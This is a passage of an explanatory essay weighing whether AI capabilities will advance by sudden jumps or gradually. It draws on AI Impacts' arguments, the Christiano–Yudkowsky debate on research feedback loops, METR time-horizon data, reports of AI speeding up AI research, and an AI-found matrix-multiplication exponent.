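One argument for a jump is that intelligence might be simple. If a single algorithm accounts for most of it, finding that algorithm might bring huge progress at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things without causing many jumps. In the break-even model, simplicity matters less than timing. A simple algorithm found early would be too expensive to run, and would become useful gradually as computers improved. It would cause a jump only if researchers found it long after they could afford to run it, the case of unused computing power discussed earlier.

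Another argument against gradual arrival is that the first general AI might start at a high level on an important measure. The first aeroplane did this on a less important one, width. It could not fly far or fast, but it was 40 feet wide, and nobody had first built flying machines the width of a sparrow. AI Impacts reply much as they did about the first scooter, by pointing to older, broader measures such as how well people can turn resources into profit. But an old measure can jump too, as explosive energy per kilogram did in 1945.

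The last of these arguments is that a developer can copy a finished AI system for almost nothing, so there might be millions of copies within days of the first system. AI Impacts point out that all software can be copied this way. A new audio player can spread to every computer in the world, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying can therefore quickly spread a jump that has already happened, but cannot create one. Running copies of a large model also costs money, because each copy needs chips.

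AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing and relied instead on the record of other technologies, where they thought jumps were extremely rare. They wrote this before finishing their survey, which found more jumps than Grace had expected. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, later gave reasons to think that AI is less likely to jump than a typical technology. He started from Sempere's figure of 24% and suggested that something like 5% might be right for AI. He pointed out that AI does not rest on entirely new physics, as the atomic bomb did, and that after 60 years of research the easiest discoveries may be gone. A jump just as AI reaches human level is also a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in its history. These adjustments are reasonable, but he arrived at the 5% by judgement.

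### When AI does AI research

AI that helps develop better AI could create a feedback loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Progress could then become very fast without any single step being large. This would be an acceleration rather than a jump, although AI Impacts notes that people would find it hard to tell the two apart if progress sped up enough.

Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers at about the time the two were contributing equally. Suppose that people produce 100 units of progress a year and AI produces 12.5, and that AI's contribution doubles every year. Their combined annual progress grows by 11% in the first year, 20% in the second and 33% in the third, when AI's contribution equals people's. In the sixth year it grows by 80%. Growth becomes much faster over the six years, but without a large jump from one year to the next.

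Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't behave so smoothly, because a tiny difference in design can make an enormous difference in output. If each fission in a reactor causes an average of 0.999 further fissions, a reaction that starts with one will die out after about 1,000, but if the average is 1.001, the reaction grows without limit.

The arithmetic is right, but a reactor at 1.001 needs 693 generations to double its output. The change looks sudden because a generation of neutrons lasts only a fraction of a second. If a generation of AI models took three months, 693 of them would take 173 years. Alexander also objected that AI has nothing like the neutrons that escape from a reactor. A researcher who finds an improvement keeps it, so the loop does not die out, though it slows down if the next improvement is harder to find.

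The course of progress depends on whether each doubling of research speed takes more or less time than the last. In the debate, Christiano imagined one doubling taking six months and the next taking three. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If each took 90% as long, they would fit into ten. If each took 10% longer, progress would continue, but the doublings would become less frequent. In practice, some limit, such as the supply of chips, would stop the first two sequences.

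Removing people from the process altogether might still cause a sudden change. The earlier formula for automating part of the economy applies to research too, so research would go a hundred times as fast once AI did 99% of it for almost nothing. Christiano expected AI to do smaller shares of the research first. Yudkowsky suspected that any AI able to do most of groundbreaking research could do all of it. Alexander sided with Christiano here, since interns already do much of the work in laboratories that still need a brilliant professor for the hardest problems.

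Christiano named one way AI research could lead to an abrupt take-off. If people refused to use AI for research, or couldn't for reasons unrelated to its ability, and that suddenly changed, progress could speed up all at once. In the break-even model, this is like an investor putting off a good project for years and then starting it with a large surplus.

### Longer tasks, sooner

The best-known record of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (cited in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). In November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, which raises the horizon's annual growth from a little over threefold to about tenfold.

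*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the updated figures, had already put the pace at about tenfold a year and dated the change to around 2024. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, because developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computation they spent on reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep rising for long. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

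The change of pace is large, but it does not amount to a jump. Each year at the new pace brings just under two years of progress at the old one. Single models have not leapt far ahead of the trend either. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of METR's estimates:

| Model | Release | Task length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
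| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 doubled the record set by GPT-5.2 two months earlier. That much progress would have taken seven months at the old pace, so the model was five months ahead. But METR's range for the model runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it may not have beaten the record, or it may have been almost two years ahead. METR had few tasks that the model could not do, which made its limit difficult to find. For the updated test, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

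Even the top of the range is far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump, but no AI model could realistically reach that threshold. At a doubling every seven months, ten years of progress is a factor of about 145,000. To reach the threshold, a model released after GPT-5.2 would have had to complete tasks that take a person more than 400 years of full-time work. At this rate, even a one-year jump would be a threefold advance and could matter a great deal.

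Jumps of several months do seem to occur. *Over eight months of progress in two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, on an index that combines many tests, and its title implies a jump of at least six months. One possible cause is the model's size. By the paper's guess, Anthropic used about 10²⁷ FLOP to train Mythos, which is close to the industry's long-run trend but may be well above the trend for Anthropic's own models. If so, progress might slow again once Anthropic's computation returned to its trend. The jump would then have come from higher spending, which is consistent with the break-even model.

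### Is AI speeding up AI?

METR later studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone can be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the same slope before and after. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, the data show a change of pace instead. Sparse records had the same effect in the earlier example of two methods.

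*Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news report, describes different results that Google DeepMind reported in October 2026. The company's internal index, built from 92 tests, had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. This is about 30% faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and investment, not to AI speeding up research.

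AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code by then. But agents handled only 11.9% of proposed code changes on their own, up from 7.5% in April, and people had to correct or contribute to the others. If most tasks still wait for a person at some stage, research will go only slightly faster, however cheaply AI does the rest.

Six weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times that using AI to help develop AI had contributed to the company's faster progress, according to Mint. The October report is better evidence because it contains measurements, but an increase that is not statistically significant may still be real. Google's 30% is also at the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The two companies could be accelerating at different rates, or at the same rate measured with different tests.

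Much of the evidence comes from tasks that computers can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three metrics, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. It finds no speed-up on a fourth, in which models have no outside tools, although there was only about a year of earlier data to compare. Developers can train models on programming and mathematics by rewarding correct answers, so progress on other skills may not have sped up as much.

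In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that progress looks slower in real work than on tests. He compares OpenAI's internal figures with forecasts based on METR's chart. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than forecast. Four months is a short period, and one company's tasks may be unusual. But real work is closer than tests to what customers pay for, so his comparison is more relevant to whether the value of AI is rising smoothly.

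### A thousand years in one step

The method taught in schools takes about n³ multiplications to multiply two square tables of numbers with n rows and n columns. Mathematicians have looked for methods that need only about n^ω, where ω is less than 3. When n doubles, the work grows eightfold if ω is 3, but less than fivefold if ω is 2.25. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and it had fallen to 2.3755 by 1990 and 2.3713 by 2024.

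In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. In November it released an AI-generated proof that no method can do better.

AI Impacts' formula gives a rough size for this jump, though the calculation is this report's own. Between 1990 and 2024 the exponent fell by 0.0041, or about 0.00012 a year. At that pace, the fall of 0.1213 from 2.3713 to 2.25 would have taken about 1,000 years. Subtracting the two years that passed makes little difference. About 97% of the progress since 1990 came in this one step.

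If the trend starts in 1969, the exponent fell by 0.436 in the 55 years to 2024. At that rate the 2026 advance is worth 15 years of progress, and the jump is only 13 years. Progress in the early years was also abrupt. Between 1979 and 1981 the record fell from 2.78 to about 2.50, a bigger drop than the one in 2026. A forecaster in 2024 would probably have trusted the 34 years of near-standstill more than the decades before them, so 1,000 years is the fairer figure. But even the longer trend puts the jump above the ten-year threshold.

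Whether practical value jumped is another matter. The exponent describes how the work grows for very large tables and leaves out a constant multiplier. Suppose that the new method takes K × n^2.25 steps and the ordinary one takes n³. The new method is faster only when

n > K^(4/3)

If K is 1,000, the method is faster for tables with more than 10,000 rows, about the size that large AI models use. If K is a million, it is faster only above 100 million rows. A table that size would have 10¹⁶ entries and fill ten million gigabytes even at one byte per entry. The record-breaking methods of 1990 to 2024 had multipliers so large that programmers never adopted them. The exponent is a feature, and it can jump by a thousand years' worth of progress without changing the computation needed to multiply the tables that people actually use.

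The case still counts against part of Christiano's argument. Mathematicians had been publishing much smaller improvements for decades, and a method with an exponent of 2.3 would have been a sensation, yet no such method came first. But few people worked on the problem and there was little money in it, so Christiano would have expected jumps to be more likely here than in a large industry. In an earlier exchange about algorithms, he guessed that about a tenth of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps. The share was similar, 14%, for the technologies in the AI Impacts survey.

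The exponent's jump also doesn't require a jump in AI. A proof is useless until it is complete. If a proof would take a mathematician six months, a system that can manage only three months of such work may produce nothing worth publishing. If the amount of work that systems can manage doubles every 3.6 months, their successors would be able to complete the proof less than four months later. Steady progress in AI can therefore produce sudden advances in other fields, and it may be impossible to foresee them from those fields' past records.
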